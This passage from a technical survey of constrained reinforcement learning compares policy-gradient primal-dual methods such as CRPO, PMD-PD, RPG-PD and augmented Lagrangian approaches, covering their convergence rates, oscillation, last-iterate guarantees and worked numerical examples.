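Each CRPO update targets either the reward or the constraint, so near the constraint limit a small estimation error can send an update in the wrong direction. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) addresses this by combining fresh samples with information about the constraint from earlier updates. On a constrained version of Cartpole, the reward rose faster than with direct switching. Reusing old samples requires weights that correct for the change of policy, and the usual remedy of clipping large weights did not stabilise the switching enough.

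At each update, CRPO may improve any one violated constraint and ignore the rest. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) considers ten Cartpole systems that share one policy but have different safety limits. It seeks to maximise the worst-case reward among the ten, subject to the worst-case constraint. Its method instead combines the systems with softmax weights, which favour the worst without ignoring the others.

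CRPO also keeps taking the same kind of reward step until the policy reaches the constraint limit. C-TRPO, which Milosevic and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes more cautious steps. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO as limiting how far one update may move the policy, using a distance that takes the constraint into account. If the policy still becomes unsafe, C-TRPO switches to a recovery step that reduces the cost, much like CRPO's.

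#### Keeping the best policy

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* criticises CRPO for oscillating near the constraint limit without keeping a record of the best feasible policy it has found. It proposes RRPO, which records that policy and uses its reward as a target. If a constraint is violated by more than the tolerance, RRPO improves that constraint. If the reward is too far below the target, it improves the reward. If everything is within tolerance, it updates the record and the target. In the printed pseudocode, this last case leaves the policy unchanged, so with exact values the method would repeat it forever unless it also took a step to improve the reward.

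Ordinary CRPO can get most of this benefit without a new update rule. The best policy in N₀ earns at least the average reward of the set, and every policy in N₀ nearly meets the limit. Returning the policy in N₀ with the highest estimated reward therefore keeps both guarantees, up to the estimation error, and removes the 21% risk of a poor draw in the example. CRPO already estimates the values needed for this choice.

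RRPO's own theorem covers problems with uncertain transition probabilities, where a policy must satisfy the constraint under the worst plausible model. Its bounds on both errors contain a term of order 1/√T and a term proportional to the range of plausible models. More training does not remove the second term. An earlier version of the proof missed this term because it bounded negative advantages incorrectly, a mistake found during the public review.

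#### Replacing the switch by a maximum

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, explain why CRPO's proof does not carry over to uncertain models. The performance difference lemma compares two policies under the same transition probabilities, but the worst-case model can differ from one policy to the next. They replace the hard switch with a single objective. Let J₀ be the expected total cost to minimise, scaled down by a large number M. Their method, RNPG, minimises

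max { J₀(π)/M, b − V_g(π) }

and each update improves whichever term is larger. In the one-state example, J₀ can be 10 − V_r. With M = 200, the two terms are equal when the policy picks A with probability 0.5025, which misses the limit by about 0.025. A larger M reduces this error and makes the method more like CRPO.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that RNPG finds a feasible policy with a gap of at most ε after on the order of 1/(ξ²ε²) updates, but here ξ is a margin by which the optimal policy itself must satisfy the constraint. Without model uncertainty, such a margin means that the constraint does not affect the best reward, because an optimal policy with a positive multiplier meets the limit exactly. The one-state example has no such margin. If the margin is unknown, their guarantee allows a violation of ε and requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates, compared with 1/ε² for CRPO without model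 uncertainty.

They also compared neural-network versions on Cartpole with random disturbances and a cost limit of 200. A robust version of CRPO earned a reward of 488 at a cost of 213, slightly over the limit. Two versions of the new method earned rewards of about 495 at costs of 178 and 198. CRPO trained fastest, in about 4,300 seconds, compared with 6,000 and 7,200 for the other two.

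## Rates faster than 1/√T, and the comparison with unconstrained methods

At γ = 0.9, the bound for unconstrained NPG is 200/T, which falls to 0.1 after 2,000 updates. The published NPG-PD bound on the optimality gap is 700/√T, which falls to 0.1 after 49 million updates. That is 24,500 times as many, a factor of 2,000 from the slower 1/√T rate multiplied by about 12 from the larger constant. The slower rate could be unavoidable for any method that handles a constraint, or it could be specific to NPG-PD and its proof.

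With the step sizes of its theorem, NPG-PD can have a constraint error of order 1/√T, so a faster rate needs a different algorithm, not just a sharper proof. In the one-state example, β is 0.2/√T, and only accumulated shortfalls can raise the multiplier λ. In each cycle λ climbs from 0 to about 2, which takes a total shortfall of 2/β = 10√T. The earlier full cycles offset only part of this shortfall, so if a run stops when λ reaches about 2, its average policy has a constraint error of order 1/√T.

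### A multiplier that reacts to the present shortfall

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, propose such an algorithm, policy mirror descent-primal dual (PMD-PD). Let h_k = b − V_g(π_k) be the shortfall at outer step k, which is negative when there is a surplus. PMD-PD weights the utility by

w_k = λ_k + β h_k

instead of λ_k. After finding the next policy, it updates the multiplier:

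λ_{k+1} = max( λ_k + β h_{k+1}, −β h_{k+1} )

The multiplier λ_k adds up past shortfalls, and the extra term βh_k accounts for the present one. The maximum keeps both λ and w from becoming negative. PMD-PD imposes no upper cap, so it can run without a value for the Slater margin ξ.

To find the next policy, PMD-PD maximises

V_r(π) + w_k V_g(π) − (τ/(1−γ)) E_{s∼d_π} [ KL(π ‖ π_k) ]

The last term penalises moving away from the current policy, much as the entropy bonus rewards staying close to the uniform policy. An inner loop of NPG steps therefore converges at a geometric rate here too. Because the penalty in PMD-PD moves with the policy, the method approaches the optimum of the original problem, without the bias that the entropy bonus introduces by always favouring the uniform policy.

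For one constraint, Liu and colleagues set τ = 2γ²β/(1−γ)³. In the one-state example with β = 1, τ is 1,620, and an outer step changes the odds of A by at most about 0.06%. Starting from even odds and λ = 0, the multiplier passes 1 after about 40 outer steps, when the utility is only about 0.04 below the limit. The swings then halve roughly every 900 outer steps. The small policy steps keep the swings small, but they would continue at the same size without the correction βh_k, which makes them die out.

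### Why the multiplier step need not shrink

In the NPG-PD proof, each update leaves an error of order β, so β must shrink as T grows. PMD-PD avoids this, and a few lines of algebra show how.

As a function of the occupancy measure, the value is linear and the averaged divergence is a Bregman divergence, a distance-like quantity that standard convex proofs can handle. The inner problem is therefore an ordinary step of convex optimisation over occupancy measures, although it is not convex in the policy parameters. With the optimal policy as the comparison, this gives

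V_r^⋆ − V_r(π_{k+1}) + w_k h_{k+1} + M_k ≤ P_k − P_{k+1} + (error of order 1/K)

Here P_k is the scaled divergence of π_k from the optimal policy, M_k is the penalty paid for moving from π_k to π_{k+1}, and K is the number of outer steps. The P terms telescope. The update rule for λ implies that

w_k h_{k+1} ≥ (λ_{k+1}² − λ_k²)/(2β) + (β/2)(h_k² − h_{k+1}²) − (β/2)(h_{k+1} − h_k)²

The first two terms on the right also telescope. The correction leaves only the squared change in the shortfall at each step, instead of a term proportional to βh_{k+1}² that would add up over the run. Small policy changes produce small changes in utility, and the chosen τ is large enough for half of M_k to cover the squared change. The sum of the optimality gaps over K outer steps therefore stays below a constant, even with β fixed, and the average gap falls as 1/K.

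Since λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + βh_{k+1}, the total constraint shortfall is at most λ_K/β. It remains to bound λ_K. By duality, a shortfall of this size can raise the total reward by at most λ^⋆λ_K/β, so the sum of the gaps is at least −λ^⋆λ_K/β. The upper bound on the same sum contains the term −λ_K²/(2β), so both bounds can hold only if λ_K stays below a constant. The constraint error of the average is therefore also of order 1/K.

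### What the PMD-PD theorem counts and covers

For one constraint, the bound on the gap is

(1/K) Σ_k ( V_r^⋆ − V_r(π_k) ) ≤ ( τ log|A|/(1−γ) + 1 + 2/(3(1−γ)) ) / K

where k runs from 1 to K. The bound on the constraint error is another constant divided by K, and this constant grows with λ^⋆. A small margin ξ can therefore still weaken the guarantee, even though the algorithm does not use ξ.

Each outer step needs about log(cK)/(1−γ) inner NPG steps, where c does not depend on K. If T is the total number of inner steps, both errors are of order log T/T.

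The averages cover the K outer policies but none of the intermediate policies in the inner loops. Surpluses at some outer steps can still cancel violations at others. The pseudocode returns "the average" of the outer policies. This has the guaranteed values only if it is a mixture policy, which draws one outer policy at random and follows it for the whole episode. A policy that averages the action probabilities in each state may not have those values. In the earlier two-state example, this averaging leads to the same infeasible policy as averaging the softmax parameters.

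In the one-state example with β = 1, the gap bound is about 11,240/K. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, PMD-PD needs about 112,000 outer steps and 23 million inner steps, more than the 17 million that NPG-PD needs with the constants from its proof. With β = 0.0186, both PMD-PD bounds fall to about 216/K, and 290,000 inner steps are enough. Tuning β for NPG-PD in the same way reduces its requirement to about 1.7 million. However, the best β for PMD-PD depends on λ^⋆, which a user does not know in advance.

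The faster rate also depends more heavily on the discount factor. Ignoring logarithms, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the steps PMD-PD needs for a given gap by 100,000 if β stays the same, compared with 10,000 for NPG-PD. Ding and colleagues add that methods with two loops often need more computation and are harder to tune.

The experiments suggest that the inner loop may matter less than the theorem implies. Liu and colleagues generated a random problem with 20 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.8 and b = 3. On logarithmic scales, the average gaps of NPG-PD and CRPO fell with a slope of about −0.5, while both errors of PMD-PD fell with slopes between −0.9 and −1. PMD-PD took only one inner step per outer step, and the penalty has no effect on that first step because its gradient is zero at the current policy. In this experiment, PMD-PD was therefore NPG-PD with a corrected multiplier, and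 the correction alone seems to have produced the faster rate. However, the experiment used only one random problem, and the theorem does not cover a single inner step.

Bossens and Nitanda extend PMD-PD to uncertain transition probabilities. With exact values and squared distance in place of the divergence, they obtain a 1/T rate for the worst-case Lagrangian. They assume that the initial distribution covers every state and that every plausible model has a policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin.

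Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) generalise the same inner step in *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the vector of values, one per reward function, as the variable of a convex problem. A convex optimisation method chooses the weights on the reward functions, and a few NPG steps then improve the weighted value while a penalty keeps the policy near the previous one, the "anchor". After about log(1/ε)/(1−γ) inner steps, the policy satisfies the inequality used in convex optimisation proofs, up to an error of ε.

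For constrained problems, Zhou and colleagues state a rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for tabular softmax policies with exact gradients, without assuming coverage or ergodicity. They also treat smooth concave objectives, such as a sum of logarithms that shares reward fairly among several users. For these objectives, the algorithm can return the best of its K policies because they can be ranked by objective value alone. In a constrained run, the policy with the highest reward may also violate the constraint most.

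### Smoothing the dual function

Another way to get a faster rate starts from the dual function D(λ), whose slope at λ is V_g − b for the policy that maximises the Lagrangian at that λ. In the one-state example, the slope jumps from −5 to 5 at λ = 1, so D has a kink at its minimum. Because the slope does not shrink near the minimum, gradient descent with a fixed step size β moves λ by 5β each time and keeps jumping back and forth across the kink.

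An entropy bonus of weight τ removes the kink. The best response is now unique and picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp((λ−1)/τ)), so the slope becomes

10/(1 + exp((1−λ)/τ)) − 5

which passes smoothly through zero at λ = 1. At that multiplier the best response picks each action half the time, which is the optimal policy. The bonus therefore also solves the earlier problem that the right multiplier does not identify the right policy. The price is a trade-off in τ. The slope changes at a rate of up to 2.5/τ, so a small τ almost restores the kink, while a large τ generally biases the policy towards randomness.

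*Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2021) shows that smoothing alone is not enough. Its method, AR-CPO, combines the entropy bonus with a small quadratic penalty on λ and Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which uses earlier steps to speed up later ones. To reach an error of ε, τ and the penalty's weight μ must both be of order ε, so the slope of the dual function can change at a rate L of order 1/ε. Each update of λ multiplies the error by about 1 − √(μ/(2L)), so on the order of 1/ε updates suffice, up to logarithms. With plain gradient descent the factor is 1 − μ/L, which brings the number of updates back to order 1/ε². For other problems whose dual function is already smooth, the accelerated method needs only on the order of 1/√ε updates.

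AR-CPO returns one policy, built by averaging the occupancy measures of all the policies in the run, with more weight on the later ones. This avoids the problem with averaging action probabilities, but it requires the exact occupancy measure of every policy or an estimate of it. The guarantee does not apply to the last policy in the run.

The proof also assumes uniform ergodicity, meaning that under each regularised best response, the starting state's influence on the distribution of states decays at a geometric rate. Li, Guan and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy because softmax policies try every action, but Liu and colleagues object that it generally fails when the aim is to avoid unsafe states altogether. Whether it holds can also depend on how the problem is modelled. In the Mars rover example, if the goal and a crash are separate states in which a run stays forever, the long-run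 distribution depends on the starting state, and the assumption fails for every policy. Merging them into one final state can restore it.

In *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021) prove a similar rate for the regularised problem, but Liu and colleagues point out that this rate becomes 1/√T for the original, unregularised problem.

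### Is 1/√T optimal?

Ding and colleagues call 1/√T "the optimal rate" in their introduction, which is wrong if they mean optimal among all policy-gradient methods for these problems, because PMD-PD has a faster rate under the same conditions (tabular softmax policies, exact values and a positive margin). After the theorem, they claim only that 1/√T matches a rate achievable in online convex minimisation. That setting is harder because the loss can change in every round, while a CMDP's reward and utility are fixed.

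Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of order 1/√T for gradient-based minimisation of convex functions with kinks, and conclude that a conventional primal-dual method could not be faster even if it had the exact best response to every multiplier. But the bound may not apply to the dual function, which has only one variable per constraint, because the hard functions used to prove it have at least as many variables as the method takes steps.

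With a single constraint, a user can bisect on the multiplier λ. Each step solves the unconstrained problem with reward r + λg at the midpoint of the current interval. If the resulting policy's utility is below the limit b, the search continues in the upper half of the interval, and otherwise in the lower half. At the end, the user mixes the policies from the two ends of the interval so that the average utility is exactly b. The mixture's optimality gap is at most a quarter of the final interval's length times 1/(1−γ), plus the error in solving the unconstrained problems.

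In the one-state example, bisection starts with multipliers between 0 and 4. Eight halvings require solving ten unconstrained problems, and they bring the gap below 0.1 if each solution is accurate to 0.05. Entropy-regularised NPG guarantees that accuracy in about 100 updates per problem, or about 1,000 in total, fewer than the 2,000 in the bound for unconstrained NPG without the entropy bonus. Bisection does not extend directly to several constraints, but *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) combines an entropy-regularised policy optimiser with Vaidya's cutting-plane method for problems with few constraints.

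Li, Guan and colleagues compare their rate with a lower bound of order 1/ε for convex problems with convex constraints. This bound does not apply to CMDPs in general, since bisection needs only on the order of log²(1/ε) updates. The sample-size lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues is on simulator calls, not policy updates. Constant-step NPG-PD cannot beat 1/T on all problems, because when every policy satisfies the constraint, the multiplier stays at zero and the method is ordinary NPG, which has this limit. These results do not establish how few updates a policy-gradient method needs when there are many constraints. Liu and colleagues leave a geometric rate as a possible goal for future work.

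### Constrained and unconstrained rates compared

All the methods in the table use tabular policies and exact values. Each NPG update counts as one step, including updates in inner loops. The last column gives the number of steps that guarantees errors of at most 0.1 in the one-state example. The numbers for NPG-PD and CRPO use the smaller constants from the proofs.

| Method | Rate | Policy covered | Further assumptions | Work besides the NPG step | Steps for 0.1 |
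|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG, no constraint | 1/T | Final policy | None | None | 2,000 |
| NPG-PD | 1/√T | Average of all T policies | Known lower bound on ξ | Multiplier update at every step | 17 million, or 1.7 million with tuned β |
| CRPO | 1/√T | Average over N₀ for the reward, each policy in N₀ for the constraint | A feasible policy exists | Constraint check at every step | 350,000 |
| PMD-PD | log T/T | Average of the K outer policies | ξ > 0, value not needed | Multiplier update after each inner loop | 23 million with β = 1, or 290,000 with tuned β |
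| AR-CPO | log² T/T | One policy built from averaged occupancy measures | Known lower bound on ξ, ergodicity | Accelerated multiplier update after each inner loop, occupancy measures for the output | Depends on the ergodicity constants |
| Bisection with regularised NPG | exp(−c√T) for some c > 0 | Mixture of two policies | One constraint, known lower bound on ξ | New multiplier after each unconstrained problem | 1,000 |

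At this accuracy, CRPO needs about as many steps as tuned PMD-PD, despite its slower rate. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 35 million steps with CRPO and about 3.4 million with PMD-PD.

The constraint therefore does not cause the difference in exponents. The difference in the third column is more fundamental. PMD-PD does not restore the steady improvement that lets the unconstrained bound cover the final policy. Growing step sizes do not restore it either, because they push the policy towards a deterministic best response, while the optimal policy may have to randomise. The guarantee for bisection covers only the mixture of its two policies. In the one-state example, the search happens to test λ = 1, where the regularised policy is already optimal, but in other problems both policies may be far from the optimum.

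## From average guarantees to guarantees for the final policy

An average over many policies can look optimal even when every policy in it is bad. Suppose a training run on the one-state example alternates between "always A" and "always B". The first policy falls short of the utility limit by 5 and the second exceeds it by 5, so the average shortfall is 0. The optimality gaps are −5 and 5, which also average to 0. The run satisfies both inequalities of a 1/√T guarantee, although half of its policies miss the limit by 5 and the other half earn no reward. Theorists call this cancellation of errors. If surpluses count as 0 rather than as negative shortfalls, the average shortfall rises to 2.5.

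### Cancellation in a run of NPG-PD

NPG-PD comes close to this alternation. On the one-state example with T = 10,000, starting with the policy after the first update, 202 consecutive policies miss the limit by nearly 5. By then the multiplier λ has risen far enough to switch the policy to B, and about 200 policies with a surplus of nearly 5 follow.

These surpluses cancel the violations. After 10,000 updates, the constraint error of the average is at most about 0.1, but the average of the positive shortfalls is still about 2.5. Longer training does not reduce the average shortfall, because the theorem's multiplier step β shrinks as 1/√T, which makes λ move more slowly and each stretch of violations last longer. With T = 1,000,000, the first stretch takes about 2,000 updates. A user who keeps the last policy will almost always get one close to "always A" or "always B", depending on where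 in the cycle the run stops.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) describes the same pattern in practice. The policy alternates between satisfying the constraints and maximising the reward, and rarely does both at once.

### What a mixture policy costs

A user can run a mixture policy, which draws one of the T policies at random for each episode. Its expected reward and utility equal the averages in the theorem, so it meets both bounds.

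Lu and colleagues object that a mixture takes a lot of memory, because the user has to store every policy from the run. For a neural network with a million parameters, storing 10,000 policies means storing ten billion numbers. They also object that the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw. If a user draws one policy from the NPG-PD run and keeps it, there is about a 50% chance that the policy misses the limit by nearly 5.

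Drawing a new policy for every episode keeps the long-run average utility near the limit, but nearly every episode has a utility close to 0 or 10. The optimal policy, which picks each action half the time at every step, has the same expected utility with a standard deviation of only about 1.15. The constraint does not distinguish between the two because it limits only the expected utility.

AR-CPO avoids the mixture by averaging occupancy measures, but it has to know or estimate those of every policy in the run.

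### Counting violations without the surpluses

Research on learning in an unknown environment measures errors by regret, the total error over K episodes. For the constraint there are two versions:

weak regret = Σ_k ( b − V_g(π_k) )

strong regret = Σ_k [ b − V_g(π_k) ]₊

Only the weak version allows cancellation. In the NPG-PD run, the strong regret grows by about 2.5 per policy.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to this distinction in 2020, according to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023). Efroni and colleagues proved that the strong regret of algorithms based on linear programming grows more slowly than K, so the error per episode tends to zero. For their Lagrangian algorithms, they could bound only the weak regret. They attributed this to the methods' oscillation, not to a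 loose proof, and asked whether any Lagrangian method could do better.

Müller and colleagues give a partial answer with OptAug-CMDP, an algorithm whose strong regret over K episodes is of order √K for both the objective and the constraint, up to logarithmic factors. If the strong regret is at most √K, at most √K/ε episodes can violate the limit by ε or more. For a million episodes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000, or 1%. A policy drawn at random from such a run is therefore very likely to be nearly feasible, which is not true of a draw from NPG-PD.

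The change that achieves this is the augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the linear price on a shortfall with a quadratic penalty. At each step the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

V_r(π) − (1/(2β)) [ λ + β ( b − V_g(π) ) ]₊²

and then sets λ to the number inside the bracket, or to zero if it is negative. In the one-state example with λ = 0 and β = 1, the maximiser picks A with probability 0.6 and falls short by 1. The multiplier then becomes 1. The next maximiser picks each action half the time, which is the optimal policy, and λ stays at 1. The ordinary Lagrangian at λ = 1 has every policy as a maximiser. The quadratic penalty removes this ambiguity because its slope changes with the shortfall.

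The environment is unknown, so OptAug-CMDP must estimate it from the episodes. The optimisation errors shrink from one policy to the next, but the proof bounds only the total of the estimation errors, so it gives no guarantee for the last policy alone.

The algorithm also needs a policy that satisfies the constraint with a known margin, which it runs for a number of episodes at the start. Müller and colleagues give the example of a slow race car that stays well inside the track. Computation is another obstacle. With the quadratic penalty, each step is no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so they solve it through a sequence of ordinary problems. With the published step sizes and accuracies, the length of this sequence grows as the fifth power of the episode number. In the hundredth episode after the initial phase, it is of order 10^10, before including constant factors.

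### The augmented Lagrangian with policy gradients

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) uses the same objective with a policy-gradient solver. Its theorem is a last-iterate guarantee, meaning that it bounds the errors of the final policy. For any β > 0, if a solver solves the t-th subproblem to an accuracy of order 1/t², the policy after T outer steps has an optimality gap and a constraint error of order 1/√T.

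The proof uses occupancy measures, although the algorithm never computes them. The reward is linear in the occupancy measure and the penalty is convex in it, so each subproblem is a concave maximisation and an existing analysis of the augmented Lagrangian method applies.

This version moves the multiplier only half as far as OptAug-CMDP does. In the one-state example with exact solutions and β = 1, the shortfalls are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the policy approaches the limit from one side.

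Most of the computation goes into solving the subproblems. For tabular policies, the solver is projected Q-ascent, which raises the probabilities of actions in proportion to their Q values and then moves to the nearest valid policy. It must recompute the reward as the policy changes, because the slope of the penalty depends on the current shortfall. The whole method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to reach errors of ε. This matches the expected count for a solver whose error falls as 1/k after k steps. The t-th subproblem then takes about t² steps, so T subproblems take about T³ steps in total, with T of order 1/ε². On a small grid task, NPG-PD oscillated while the new method converged smoothly.

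### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

A simpler algorithm keeps the one-step updates of NPG-PD and damps them. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ ( H(π) + λ²/2 )

H(π) is the discounted entropy of the policy. The policy maximises L_τ, so it receives a bonus for randomness, and the multiplier minimises L_τ, so it pays a penalty for being large. Their method, RPG-PD, uses one step size α for both updates:

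π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s)^(1−ατ) exp( α Q_t(s, a) )

λ_{t+1} = clip( (1 − ατ) λ_t + α ( b − V_g(π_t) ) )

Here Q_t is the value of the combined reward r + λ_t g plus the entropy bonuses of later steps. (The method also keeps every action's probability above a small floor.)

The factors 1 − ατ gradually reduce the influence of past updates on both players. In the NPG-PD run, the odds of A grew to about 10^310 to 1 because every update in favour of A kept its full weight. With these factors, τ = 0.1 and even starting odds, the odds in the same example can never exceed e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

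#### Contraction towards a unique saddle point

A saddle point is a pair (π, λ) at which no other policy raises the Lagrangian and no other multiplier lowers it. L_τ has exactly one saddle point. The one-state example also has only one without regularisation, at p = 1/2 and λ = 1, but the plain updates spiral outwards when they are close to it. With α = 0.01, each swing is slightly larger than the last, whereas adding regularisation with τ = 0.1 makes the swings halve about every 790 updates. The swings shrink only if α is below about 0.8τ, because larger steps overshoot by more than the regularisation can correct.

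The general proof measures the distance to the saddle point (π_τ^⋆, λ_τ^⋆) by

Φ_t = (1/(1−γ)) E_{s∼d} [ KL(π_τ^⋆ ‖ π_t) ] + (λ_τ^⋆ − λ_t)²/2

where d contains the state visits of π_τ^⋆. An update affects Φ in two ways. The regularisation removes a share ατ of it, and the finite step adds at most a constant times α². Repeating this gives

Φ_{t+1} ≤ exp(−ατt) Φ₁ + Cα/τ

The first term vanishes geometrically, leaving the second. This bound can be very loose. In the one-state example with α = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the second term is nearly 100, even though the swings die out.

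#### Bias against speed

The saddle point of L_τ differs slightly from the solution of the original problem. In the one-state example with τ = 0.1, its policy picks A with probability 0.51 and misses the limit by 0.1. A smaller τ reduces this bias but also weakens the damping.

The errors in reward and utility are proportional to √Φ, so an accuracy of ε requires α/τ to be of order ε². The first term then takes about 1/(ατ), or 1/(ε²τ²), updates to vanish. Ding and colleagues choose τ of order ε², so the total number of updates is of order 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every policy after that point in the run.

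An experiment compared four methods on one problem, using τ = 0.08 for RPG-PD. NPG-PD oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD oscillated at first, then settled and met the constraint, though the bias slightly lowered its reward. A method that adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering, hardly oscillated but earned much less reward.

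*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), a later paper led by Müller, extends the regularised scheme to any number of constraints in problems with a finite number of steps. With several constraints, it is difficult to bound each one's violation separately in the original, unregularised problem. Lu and colleagues list the extended scheme's rate with exact values as 1/ε¹⁰.

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, attribute much of this number of updates to the cap on the multiplier. The 2024 proof lets the cap grow as 1/ε, which forces τ down to order ε². Tran and colleagues keep the cap fixed, but large enough that λ_τ^⋆ always lies strictly below it. The slope of L_τ in λ is then zero at the saddle point unless λ_τ^⋆ is zero, so the regularised optimum misses the limit by exactly τλ_τ^⋆,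 which is the 0.1 in the example. Because this bias is of order τ, τ can be of order ε, and with exact values their recursion then needs only about 1/ε⁴ updates.

Tran and colleagues' main results are for a learner that has to explore an unknown environment. Estimation errors add a term to the recursion at each update. If the learner collects fresh episodes for every policy, it needs about 1/ε⁶ episodes for each of 1/ε⁴ updates, or 1/ε¹⁰ in total. If it adds one episode per update and reuses all the old ones, the total falls to 1/ε⁶. For tabular problems, they compare this with 1/ε¹⁴ for the 2024 method. Their theorems also cover large state spaces with suitable structure.

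In a small synthetic problem, the method oscillated more over 15,000 updates without regularisation than with it, whether the data was fresh or reused.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods can also make the swings die out without regularisation, and so without the bias it introduces. They first take a provisional step using the previous gradient, then compute the gradient at the provisional point and use it to take the real step from the original point. Each player's update therefore accounts for the other's likely next position. The correction βh_k in PMD-PD has a similar effect on the multiplier.

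Ding and colleagues' second method, OPG-PD, applies optimistic updates to action probabilities with a squared-distance penalty. In the one-state example, the dynamics are linear as long as no probability reaches 0 or 1. With a step size of 0.1, each plain update enlarges the swings by about 2.5%, while each optimistic update shrinks them by about 2.7%, so the swings halve every 26 optimistic updates.

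The theorem for OPG-PD gives a geometric rate, and on the order of log²(1/ε) updates bring both errors of the last policy below ε. It assumes that all optimal policies visit the states equally often and that ρ is positive in every state. It also requires very small steps. In the one-state example they can be at most 0.000125, and at that size the swings take about 18 million updates to halve. The rate also contains a problem-dependent constant that is hard to compute. Lu and colleagues describe the constants as potentially unbounded.

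In Ding and colleagues' comparison, OPG-PD barely oscillated and earned the highest reward of the four methods. Known results on optimistic methods in games do not directly cover OPG-PD. The Lagrangian is not concave in the policy, and a constrained problem may have no policy that is optimal from every state, so the proof cannot treat each state as a separate game.

ReLOAD also uses optimistic updates, and Moskovitz and colleagues tested it on a range of discrete and continuous tasks. They prove last-iterate convergence, but without a rate. According to Müller and colleagues, the proof requires full knowledge of the environment and covers only an idealised version with implicit updates, where each update depends on its own result.

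### From dual descent to a single loop

The entropy bonus makes the best response to each multiplier unique, so an algorithm can search for the multiplier first and compute the policy afterwards. Ying, Ding and Lavaei use this approach, called dual descent, as do Gladin and colleagues. Both methods have an inner loop that solves a regularised problem for every multiplier. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the method of Ying, Ding and Lavaei needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations with several constraints and log(1/ε) with one. Gladin and colleagues' method needs log(1/ε) evaluations with several constraints, but only when ε is very small. All these results assume coverage.

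C-PG (Montenegro et al., 2024) regularises only the multiplier. In the same comparison, its last-iterate rate for tabular policies is 1/ε², again with coverage and constants that may be unbounded.

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues removed the coverage assumption from dual descent and then reduced the inner loop to a single policy step. Their algorithm adds an entropy bonus of weight τ to the reward and a penalty μλ²/2 to the dual function. Each round runs n steps of entropy-regularised NPG, followed by one multiplier step of size β.

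After the last round, the algorithm fixes the multiplier, returns to the initial policy, and takes on the order of log(1/ε) more NPG steps. These steps produce a single stochastic policy that a user can store and run. The guarantee covers this policy rather than the last one in the main loop.

#### Tracking a moving target

With n = 1, the policy never fully solves the problem for the current multiplier. The proof shows that it stays close enough. Call the best response to λ_t the target at round t. One multiplier step changes λ by an amount of order β, so the target moves only a little. The current policy was close to the old target and is therefore still fairly close to the new one, and one NPG step closes part of the remaining distance. For a single constraint, the tracking error Ψ_t satisfies

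Ψ_{t+1} ≤ ((1+γ)/2) ( Ψ_t + 2 |λ_{t+1} − λ_t| / (1−γ)² )

With γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 0.95, so the tracking error settles at no more than 19 times the contribution of one multiplier step. (The paper gives the change in λ as order βμ. The update rule makes it order β, which also agrees with the stated rates.)

A tracking error makes the algorithm compute the slope of the dual function from the wrong policy. Let δ be the resulting error in the slope. The penalty on λ makes old errors decay at a rate βμ, so they add up to about δ/μ in the multiplier. This produces an error of about δ/(μτ) in the output policy. Keeping the bias at order ε requires τ and μ of order ε, so δ has to be of order ε³ for the policy error to be of order ε as well.

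The number of rounds is about 1/(βμ), up to logarithmic factors, so the rate depends on how large β can be:

- With an inner loop of about log(1/ε) steps, δ is negligible. β can be of order ε, which gives 1/ε² gradient evaluations.
- With one policy step per round, δ is of order β/τ. β has to be of order ε⁴, which gives 1/ε⁵.
- With one policy step and a warm start, δ is of order (β/τ)². β can be of order ε^2.5, which gives 1/ε^3.5.

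A warm start solves the problem for the first multiplier accurately before the main loop begins, which takes only about log(1/ε) steps. When the policy is close to its target, an NPG step roughly squares the error instead of multiplying it by a constant. The warm start puts the policy in this region, and small multiplier steps keep it there. With n policy steps per round, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^n, so taking two steps instead of one reduces it from 3.5 to 2.75. The penalty on λ is also essential for these rates. Without it, the method with one policy step and no warm start needs about 1/ε⁷ evaluations.

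In the one-state example, a single NPG step with the prescribed step size reaches the target exactly, because there are no later states to account for. Starting from λ = 0 with τ = μ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the policy picks A with probability 0.511 after 18 rounds. It then settles at 0.51, where the bias causes a constraint error of 0.1. For these settings, the convergence lemma holds only for β up to about 0.0002, and a β that small would require about a hundred times as many rounds.

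On a tabular task, Lu and colleagues also compared the version of their method that uses a warm start and one policy step per round against five other methods, including RPG-PD, ReLOAD and the augmented Lagrangian method. They tuned every method by grid search, and theirs converged fastest and did not oscillate.

### The coverage assumption

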